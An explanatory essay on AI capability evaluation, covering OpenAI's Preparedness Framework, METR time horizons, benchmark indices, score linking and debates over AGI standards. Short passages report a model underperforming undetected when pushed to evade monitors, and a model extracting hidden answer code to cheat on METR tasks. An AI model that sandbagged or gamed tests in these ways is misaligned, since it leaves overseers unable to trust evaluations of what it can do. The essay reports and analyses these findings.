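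The harder test was not enough to settle the rating, because it covered one program and the threshold refers to many hardened systems. OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that broke out of the protected environment and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control. OpenAI still had to judge that success on the systems it described would extend to "many" others.

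Low scores may also become less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to do so. OpenAI obtained this result by pushing the model to evade its monitors, and it found no general increase in violations of safety rules. But a test cannot rule out a danger if the model can hide the relevant ability. In that case, the 2025 framework calls for testing methods that overcome the problem or a cautious estimate of the model's true ability.

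### Did OpenAI loosen its thresholds as models approached them?

In a review of the 2025 framework, Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI downgraded or excluded important risks and published an incomplete list of the changes. The timing could support a suspicion that the company changed the framework to accommodate its next models. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm, and in June it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

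However, the revision largely kept the main way to reach that High biology rating, since a model that could help people with basic training create known threats still qualified. Mowshowitz had complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his review of the first version, that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, and the revision made the Critical level for cybersecurity easier to reach. The criticism that OpenAI loosened its framework applies much better to persuasion and autonomous replication, because OpenAI removed the levels for both.

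A developer can also loosen its obligations without changing a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when the same capability is available elsewhere. But the company that estimates the added risk is also the one that wants to catch up with a competitor.

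Another problem, raised in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. The framework only required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the 2025 definition, making it the first model to reach that threshold. This is the clearest evidence that developers don't always rewrite a threshold to keep a model from reaching it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid the rating, had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and accepted limits on who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The easier 2025 wording may have made the designation possible, since success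 against a browser and an operating system would not show that Astra could break into all software.

OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before the designation, and released Astra two days after the designation, having decided that its safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring to catch some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. Under the 2023 rules, these measures would have had to lower Astra's rating to Medium before its release. OpenAI did not publish a rating on that basis, so the designation alone does not show whether Astra would have passed the older rule.

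In August, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy again as models approached or crossed its thresholds. The 2023 version made a Preparedness team responsible for running the tests and proposing changes to the levels. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

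## Can ratings be kept comparable when the test or the scale changes?

OpenAI did not convert its old Low and Medium ratings, but organisations that rate models with numbers can often recalculate old results on a new scale. METR, the ranking company Artificial Analysis and the research institute Epoch AI have all changed scales that were already in use, and some models' ratings changed a lot as a result.

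### METR's time horizon

METR rates a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours.

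To find the horizon, METR runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. METR (March 2026) gives the formula for the chance of success $p$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the model has a 50% chance of success. With natural logarithms, a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 has an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model to best match its results. A new model's results therefore can't change an old model's horizon, but a new set of tasks can.

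METR (January 2026) replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The new suite changed the horizons as follows, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
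| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Progress now looks faster because the early models' horizons fell and the later ones' rose. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of GPT-4 (0314) under the old suite and 91 times under the new one. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

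Most of the new estimates lie within the old 95% confidence intervals, but those were very wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes after METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

METR also changed its testing software in January, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it compared five models' results on the old tasks under both programs. With Inspect, Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270 and o3 from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The new software doesn't explain Opus 4.5's rise to 320, since its result on the old tasks fell. METR attributes most of the changes across models to the new tasks and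 to chance variation between runs.

About a month later, on 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation had penalized large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Effectively removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less, although the tasks and the models' answers stayed the same.

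The way cheating is counted changes the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol much more. METR (June 2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no results. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

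### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of about ten tests, and the company replaces some of them every few months. Version 4.1 upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights (Artificial Analysis, June 2026). Version 4.1.1 upgraded the models that grade the answers, which raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged (Artificial Analysis, August 2026). Claude Opus 5 led that version with a score of 63.

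Opus 5 scored 51 on version 4.3 in September. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53, so someone who followed only the top score would have thought the best AI had become ten points worse.

In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which covers workflows in areas such as finance, sales and support. The new tests carry 10% and 5% of the weight, respectively.

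These changes can't explain all of Opus 5's 12-point drop, assuming both scores come from the same settings. The model scores 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so even if it had scored 100% on the old edition, the switch would have lowered its index score by only 5.1 points. The other replacement could have lowered it by at most 5. At least a point or two of the drop must therefore have come from version 4.2, which was also part of the company's effort to reduce saturation and make the index harder to game.

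Adding a fixed number of points does not convert a score from one version to another, because each model does better on some of the replaced tests than on others. But Artificial Analysis also rates older models on the new version, so readers can compare models on that version. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47 on version 4.3, six points below Astra. Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for 1.9 of those points, because Astra leads by 19.2 percentage points on that test, which has a 10% weight.

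The Artificial Analysis index had reached version 5.0.1 by late November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes the leading models as tied at 62 on it, as long as Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum setting. The tests had changed since Opus 5 scored 63 in August, so the similar scores don't show that models made no progress in those three months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

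Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability from the benchmarks the model has taken, allowing for how difficult they are, rather than averaging the scores. Old scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI updates the index. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition of the tables and 142.7 in a later one.

That is a small change on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores have risen 14 points a year since late 2024, so 0.4 points equals about ten days of progress. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's in-house version of the index. The two rates cover different periods, so their difference doesn't show that progress has accelerated.

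### How linking works

Linking is the statistical placement of results from different tests on one scale, by way of systems or items common to both. It usually relies on item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. In the theory's two-parameter form, the chance $P$ that a test-taker gets an item right is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

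The test-taker's ability is $\theta$ and the item's difficulty is $b$. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination $a$ sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. In the simpler Rasch model, every item has the same discrimination.

METR's curve has the same form, with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty, but its slope $\beta$ varies by model, whereas $a$ varies by item. METR also bases each task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, while item response theory usually estimates difficulty from the test results.

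Suppose $a = 1$ and all the questions in a test are equally difficult, so the expected score is $P$. A model of ability 2.0 scores $\sigma(1.39)$, or 80%, on a test of difficulty 0.61. On a successor test of difficulty 4.94, it scores $\sigma(-2.94)$, or 5%, although its ability is still 2.0.

In practice, testers have only the scores and must work backwards to the abilities and difficulties. They can do this by converting each score into log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, which equal $\theta - b$ when $a = 1$. If a model has taken both tests, subtracting one result from the other removes its ability and leaves the gap between the tests:

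$$\ln\frac{P_1}{1-P_1} - \ln\frac{P_2}{1-P_2} = (\theta - b_1) - (\theta - b_2) = b_2 - b_1$$

Suppose that three models have taken both tests:

| Model | Easier test | Harder test | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 4.33 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 4.39 |
| C | 60% | 2% | 4.30 |

The average gap between the two tests is 4.34, so if the testers keep the easier test at 0.61, the harder one is at 4.95. The 0.61 is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores.

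A new model D takes only the harder test and scores 30%. Its log-odds are −0.85, so its ability is 4.95 − 0.85 = 4.10. The formula predicts that D would score 97% on the easier test, and the testers can compare D with models A, B and C without running that test.

This also shows how an old score can shift on a scale like Epoch AI's. If another model takes both tests and has a gap of 4.60, the average gap rises to 4.41. Model D's ability then rises from 4.10 to 4.17, although nobody has retested it.

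If the tests also differ in discrimination, testers need at least two shared models with different abilities to link them, because they have to estimate both the difficulty and the discrimination of the new test. They can also link tests through shared tasks. For instance, METR's version 1.1 contains 102 tasks unchanged from version 1.0.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. It puts the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. According to *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang et al., 2026), the method combines results from very different benchmarks into a single ability curve, which shows progress accelerating. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) calls the method a sound framework for extrapolating AI capabilities and cites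 an estimate by Ho and colleagues that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year.

Their endorsement doesn't show how accurate the links are. A more direct test is to hide some results, predict them from the others and measure the error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) does this for METR's scale, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian allows a curved relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The resulting time horizons predict held-out results better.

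### When a link is weak

A score near 0% or 100% gives an imprecise estimate of a model's ability. With $a = 1$ and $n$ questions, the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{nP(1-P)}$. On 100 questions, that is 0.20 for a score of 50%, 0.46 for 5% and 1.0 for 1%. A score of exactly 0% or 100% gives no finite estimate. Scores like those at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when the best models scored below 1%, would be a very poor basis for a link.

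METR has a similar problem at the top of its scale. Its version 1.1 suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so results on shorter tasks largely determine the upper end of the curve. In one experiment, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This better record lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower and move the 50% point towards longer tasks.

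Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Using only METR's private tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public tasks. In a January 2026 post for METR, one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and had already described the expanded task suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report.

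The link between two tests has its own error. If each test in the worked example has 100 questions, the standard error of the 4.34 gap is about 0.34, compared with 0.22 for model D's own result. An error in the gap shifts the ratings of all models that took only the harder test by the same amount. It doesn't affect comparisons among those models, but it could make a whole generation look better or worse than the one before.

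More shared models would reduce this error, but they become harder to find as developers retire old ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the testing software. METR did run an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them.

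To calculate its trend since 2019, METR combined version 1.0 figures for the three oldest models with version 1.1 figures for the rest. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. The match is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because both calculations use the same figures for the three oldest models, which strongly influence a long trend.

A link can also adjust for a change of harness. Meng and colleagues point out that testers usually run newer models with newer harnesses, so on agent benchmarks it is almost impossible to separate improvements in the models from improvements in the harnesses. METR avoided this problem in its comparison of Vivaria and Inspect by running the same models on the same tasks under both.

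### Is there only one ability to measure?

The formula uses a single ability value for each model to predict its results on every test. If one model is better at mathematics and another at law, one value per model cannot predict their scores on both subjects, and their ranking will depend on which tests the scale includes.

In METR's data, human time doesn't fully determine how difficult a task is for AI. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. If only human time mattered, it would succeed about half the time on nearly all of them. Some tasks might simply be harder or easier than their human times suggest, so these results don't prove that the tasks test several abilities.

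Fithian finds that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small difference in ability can correspond to a large difference in horizon, which may help explain why the GPT-4 versions lost such a large share of their horizons in January 2026.

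Meng and colleagues test whether a single measure of ability is enough to describe how models have improved. In METR's data, a Rasch model with one rising ability largely reproduces recent models' apparent tendency to gain most on harder tasks. Once models solve nearly all the easy tasks, any further improvement can only show up on the harder ones, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that recent models have improved in a different way from earlier ones.

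To look for a remaining difference, the researchers used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that models solve without an agent harness. Their data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, then used those estimates to predict results on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 did better than predicted by about 0.40 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from 18% to 25%.

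An effect of this size would distort a link. If model D belonged to the newer group and had the same advantage on the harder test, its ability would be estimated at 4.10, compared with about 3.70 based on its results on easier problems. This difference is larger than the standard error of the link.

The 0.40 estimate depends on an assumption about discrimination. When Meng and colleagues tried to estimate discrimination and the advantage on hard problems together, the results were unstable, and the advantage could change sign depending on where the calculation started. They fixed discrimination in advance instead, and 0.40 is the estimate under their most conservative assumption. They also limit the finding to competitive programming. For this kind of task, a single ability seems a good first approximation.

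A common scale is probably a worse approximation when the tasks differ more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A scale built from coding results would probably overestimate these models on such tasks.

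### How to make a re-rating traceable

A linked score is an estimate, so readers also need the original result and the conditions behind it. METR publishes versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time horizons on the same page, so readers can see both of Opus 4.5's scores. The page also provides the raw data, the analysis code and a dated list of changes.

Figures from different versions are still easy to mix up. The FAQ on METR's page gives GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the version 1.0 figure of 138 minutes, not the version 1.1 figure of 214 minutes. The version label alone isn't always enough to identify a figure, because METR kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1" after the correction of March 2026. A complete record would also give the date, for example "Claude Opus 4.5: 320 minutes (170–729), Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026; previously 289 minutes (110–1,268), Time Horizon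 1.0".

People who copy scores from elsewhere need the same information. Sebastian Raschka records the date he collected the Artificial Analysis scores in his gallery of language models. Before his software updates a score, it checks the exact model name and the index version, since scores may differ between versions because of changes in the tests as well as the models. A placement on a level scheme also needs a date and an edition, as shown by the September 2023 ratings in "Levels of AGI".

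When testers introduce a new version, they can run some models on both versions and publish the scores side by side. This gives readers a direct comparison and provides the shared models needed to link the two versions' scores. Testers have to do this before the developers retire those models.

Testers can also keep the models' full outputs. METR could calculate three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it could count the attempts that involved cheating in different ways. Publishing full outputs might reveal private tasks, but testers can keep the outputs private and publish only whether each attempt passed. Other researchers can then fit a different curve to the results, though they can't check the grading.

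## Is there an AI effect, and have the standards for AGI risen or fallen?

People have often stopped counting an ability as intelligence once a machine had it, sometimes for good reasons. Linking scores from different tests cannot settle whether they were right, because the dispute is about what a high score is evidence of. Some people complain that the standards for AGI have risen and others that they have fallen. Both are partly right, since different people changed different standards.

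### Origins of the idea

In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever researchers got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. She also wrote that other fields absorbed the AI techniques that proved useful, which left AI researchers with the problems they hadn't solved.

The AI effect involves a change of standard only when critics respond to a machine's success by saying that the task takes no intelligence. Speech recognition was once a central problem in AI and became ordinary engineering as it became reliable. It could lose the "AI" label this way without anyone deciding that understanding speech takes no intelligence. Useful techniques seem less likely to lose the label now that companies advertise their products as "AI".

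The best-known version of the idea comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, reported it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later gave his wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter's version is about what the name of a research field covers, which can change without harm. Under Tesler's version, no machine could ever be intelligent, because an ability would stop counting as intelligence once a machine had it.

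The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 2002 that the AI effect occurs because once people understand how a system does something, it stops seeming magical and they call it just computation. But understanding a process can't be enough to disqualify it as intelligence, or people would stop being intelligent as soon as neuroscientists fully explained the brain. A critic needs to say what is wrong with the particular process, for example that it only works on questions the system has already seen.

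McCorduck, Tesler and Brooks described a reaction they had noticed. They did not count how often critics changed their standards rather than conceding the point, so their remarks don't show how common the reaction is.

### Chess

In one of the clearest examples, Hofstadter himself speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

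In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although Kasparov won the match. Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second and could only play chess.

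Hofstadter had predicted that a champion chess program would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue clearly wasn't, since it couldn't hold a conversation. He changed his mind about chess only after a machine had played it well, which looks like moving the goalposts, but keeping the old standard would have required him to call Deep Blue generally intelligent.

His claim that chess doesn't require thought is harder to defend, because it assumes that searching through millions of positions isn't a kind of thinking. Someone could equally say that Deep Blue thought about chess differently from Kasparov. The matches showed that a system can play excellent chess without general intelligence, but not that chess requires no intelligence at all. The Levels of AGI scheme avoids this problem by rating Deep Blue as excellent but narrow.

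### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Turing forecast that in about 50 years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

Philosophers objected to the Turing test long before any machine did well on it. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could produce all the right answers by manipulating symbols it didn't understand. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up a stored reply for every possible conversation. A contest in 2014 probably hurt the test's reputation further. The organisers declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled a third of the judges, but it had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused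 gaps in its knowledge and English.

The first tests of GPT-4 used a simpler version, in which the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced judges it was human in 49.7% of games, while people did so in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. They counted this as a pass because judges did no better than chance at recognising GPT-4 as a machine. But GPT-4 would have failed a standard that required it to convince judges as often as people did.

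*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) returned to Turing's three-party design, in which a judge compares a machine directly with a person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported the results in full and added a longer test. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as judges and human witnesses. A judge wrote to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the one who seemed human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose it, so 50% means judges could not tell the difference.

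Some models received brief instructions to convince the judge, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | Win rate, undergraduate judges | Win rate, online judges |
|---|---|---|
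| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time. This result does not depend on judges being rushed. In a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, GPT-5 with the same persona prompt won 59% of its games, while ELIZA won 17%. The longer version used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

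Without the persona, GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't invalidate the pass, since every AI system requires some instruction. But the prompt supplied part of what the test was supposed to measure. Bergen acknowledges this in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggesting that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

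The pass mark also matters. Turing's forecast implies a win rate of 30%, which GPT-4.5 exceeded even without the persona. Jones and Bergen instead count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule is stricter, but its result depends on the number of games. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 games with online judges, which is not significantly below 50%. The same percentage in 1,000 games would be, and the model would clearly fail. GPT-4.5 with the persona avoids this problem because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

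The judges rarely looked for the kind of intelligence that Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their choices by citing style and the flow of the conversation. Ignorance of something was one of their more reliable clues that a witness was human. A model that displayed all its knowledge would therefore probably do worse, which makes the test a poor measure of a system's intelligence.

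Jones and Bergen now describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. They had already mentioned its "known limitations as a test of intelligence" in 2023, when GPT-4 was still far behind people, so their current description is less likely to be a reaction to GPT-4.5. Searle and Block had objected to the test decades before that model, though their objections may have been wrong.

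The test can also become harder without any change to its rules. Judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and that idea changes as they gain experience with chatbots. If they learn to recognise GPT-4.5's slang, the same model with the same prompt will win less often.

### What the experiments measured

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin gave the name "AI effect" to a result from five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with 20 human attributes, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023). AI shares ten of these to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, including humour, morality and love, seemed distinctively human. A survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but only slightly for the shared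 ones and much more for the distinctive ones.

About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further experiments tested whether the effect came from merely thinking about something humanlike but not human, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. The effect remained, and telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce it.

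Participants did not rate shared attributes such as logic and language as less essential to being human, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. This seriously weakens the case for citing the study as proof of the AI effect in its usual sense, where people demote an ability because machines have acquired it. Participants were also not rating what counts as intelligence, and someone can think love is essential to being human without thinking it is a form of intelligence.

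A reliable effect in samples this large may also be small. With 400 people in each group, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.2 standard deviations. Santoro and Monin add, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that they collected the data before ChatGPT became widely known. They leave open whether people who use such systems every day still react the same way.

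Across three later experiments with 920 participants, people who saw robots as more capable of thinking and acting for themselves rated that capacity as less essential to humanity. A feeling that robots threatened human distinctiveness accounted for the lower ratings. This finding is closer to what McCorduck described, but it again concerns what makes people human.

Other studies found that AI sometimes leads people to distinguish less sharply between humans and machines. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked participants about agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards, participants rated their own agency and experience more highly but considered both less uniquely human. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that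 socially and emotionally capable AI can make people see other people as less human. But when the AI had abilities incompatible with being human, people contrasted humans with it instead. People probably have no single reaction to capable machines.

All these studies deal with public opinion, and none examined how researchers decide to replace a benchmark or rewrite a definition. Researchers may feel the same threat to human uniqueness, but they also have motives the participants lacked, such as wanting a test that still separates models or wanting their own model to pass. The experiments make biased revision somewhat more plausible, but they are not evidence that any particular revision was biased.

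People can also make the opposite mistake and see a mind in a very simple program. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot to which people attributed human qualities. The effect may partly explain ELIZA's 23% win rate in the Turing test, but some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Those judges had a mistaken idea of how an AI behaves and did not necessarily find any depth in the program's replies.

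The tendency to see minds in machines also has limits. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025) that many users nevertheless attribute mental states to language models, often against expert opinion. They distinguish these beliefs from judgements of intelligence, so a person may think a chatbot reasons well but feels nothing.

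### The case that the bar has risen

In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, November 2025), Deni Ellis Béchard argues that a visitor from 1995 would probably call today's AI intelligent. Chess mattered less to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won, and the Turing test result of 2025 barely made the news. Béchard cites Hofstadter's view that people redraw the boundary of real intelligence to keep humanity distinct, and call whatever machines can do merely mechanical.

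His best evidence is how much people now expect of AI. In his half-joking list, an AI should solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market. Hardly anyone can do even one of these things, so almost every human would fail a test that required all of them to count as humanlike.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 argument that language models were already AGI supports the same view. They claimed that these models could competently perform almost any information task that people can set in ordinary language and score. In their argument, making mistakes doesn't disqualify a model any more than it disqualifies a person.

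The imagined visitor from 1995 is weaker evidence than he seems. People who can write a good legal document can usually do many other things too, such as remember a client from one day to the next. The visitor would assume the machine could as well, and might change his mind after using it for a week. Béchard himself thinks something is still missing.

He also treats the concept of AGI as a product of the rising bar. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and others popularised it in the 2000s. But the term refers to a different goal, competence across many fields. Deep Blue never came close to that, and its success at chess still stands.

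### The case that the bar has fallen

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks companies and enthusiasts are lowering the standard for AGI to fit what they can build. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he defends a definition he wrote in May 2023. It requires intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term AGI, approved the definition at the time.

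Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also proposed concrete tests. An AGI should be able to explain the characters' motives after watching a film or reading a novel, and work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The hardest tests included translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

Marcus objects to definitions that replace these cognitive criteria with economic ones. He points out that a company could meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work, by building a separate specialised system for each job, none of which would be general. He also cites a report by the news site The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a definition based on $100 billion in profits, and he remarks that the iPhone met that definition long ago.

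Marcus is right that a profit target doesn't measure intelligence. OpenAI's charter is a less convincing example of falling standards. He contrasts its economic definition of AGI with the company's February 2023 wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but OpenAI published the charter in 2018, so the economic definition came first. That definition isn't an easy standard either, since Morris and colleagues equated it with Virtuoso AGI.

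His charge applies better to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, whom he accuses of fitting the definition to whatever AI systems happened to do. He replies that the models of 2023 could not reliably write a biography without inventing facts or play high-level chess without making illegal moves. These failures are evidence against the claim that models were generally competent at the time, but later models may not share them.

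Contracts give companies a financial interest in how AGI is defined. Scientific American reports that Microsoft and OpenAI updated their agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft keeps its special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts must now verify that claim. Microsoft also has rights to models developed after AGI, through 2032. OpenAI could therefore benefit from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, although the rights through 2032 reduce the stakes. Béchard asks how the panel's members will recognise human-level intelligence.

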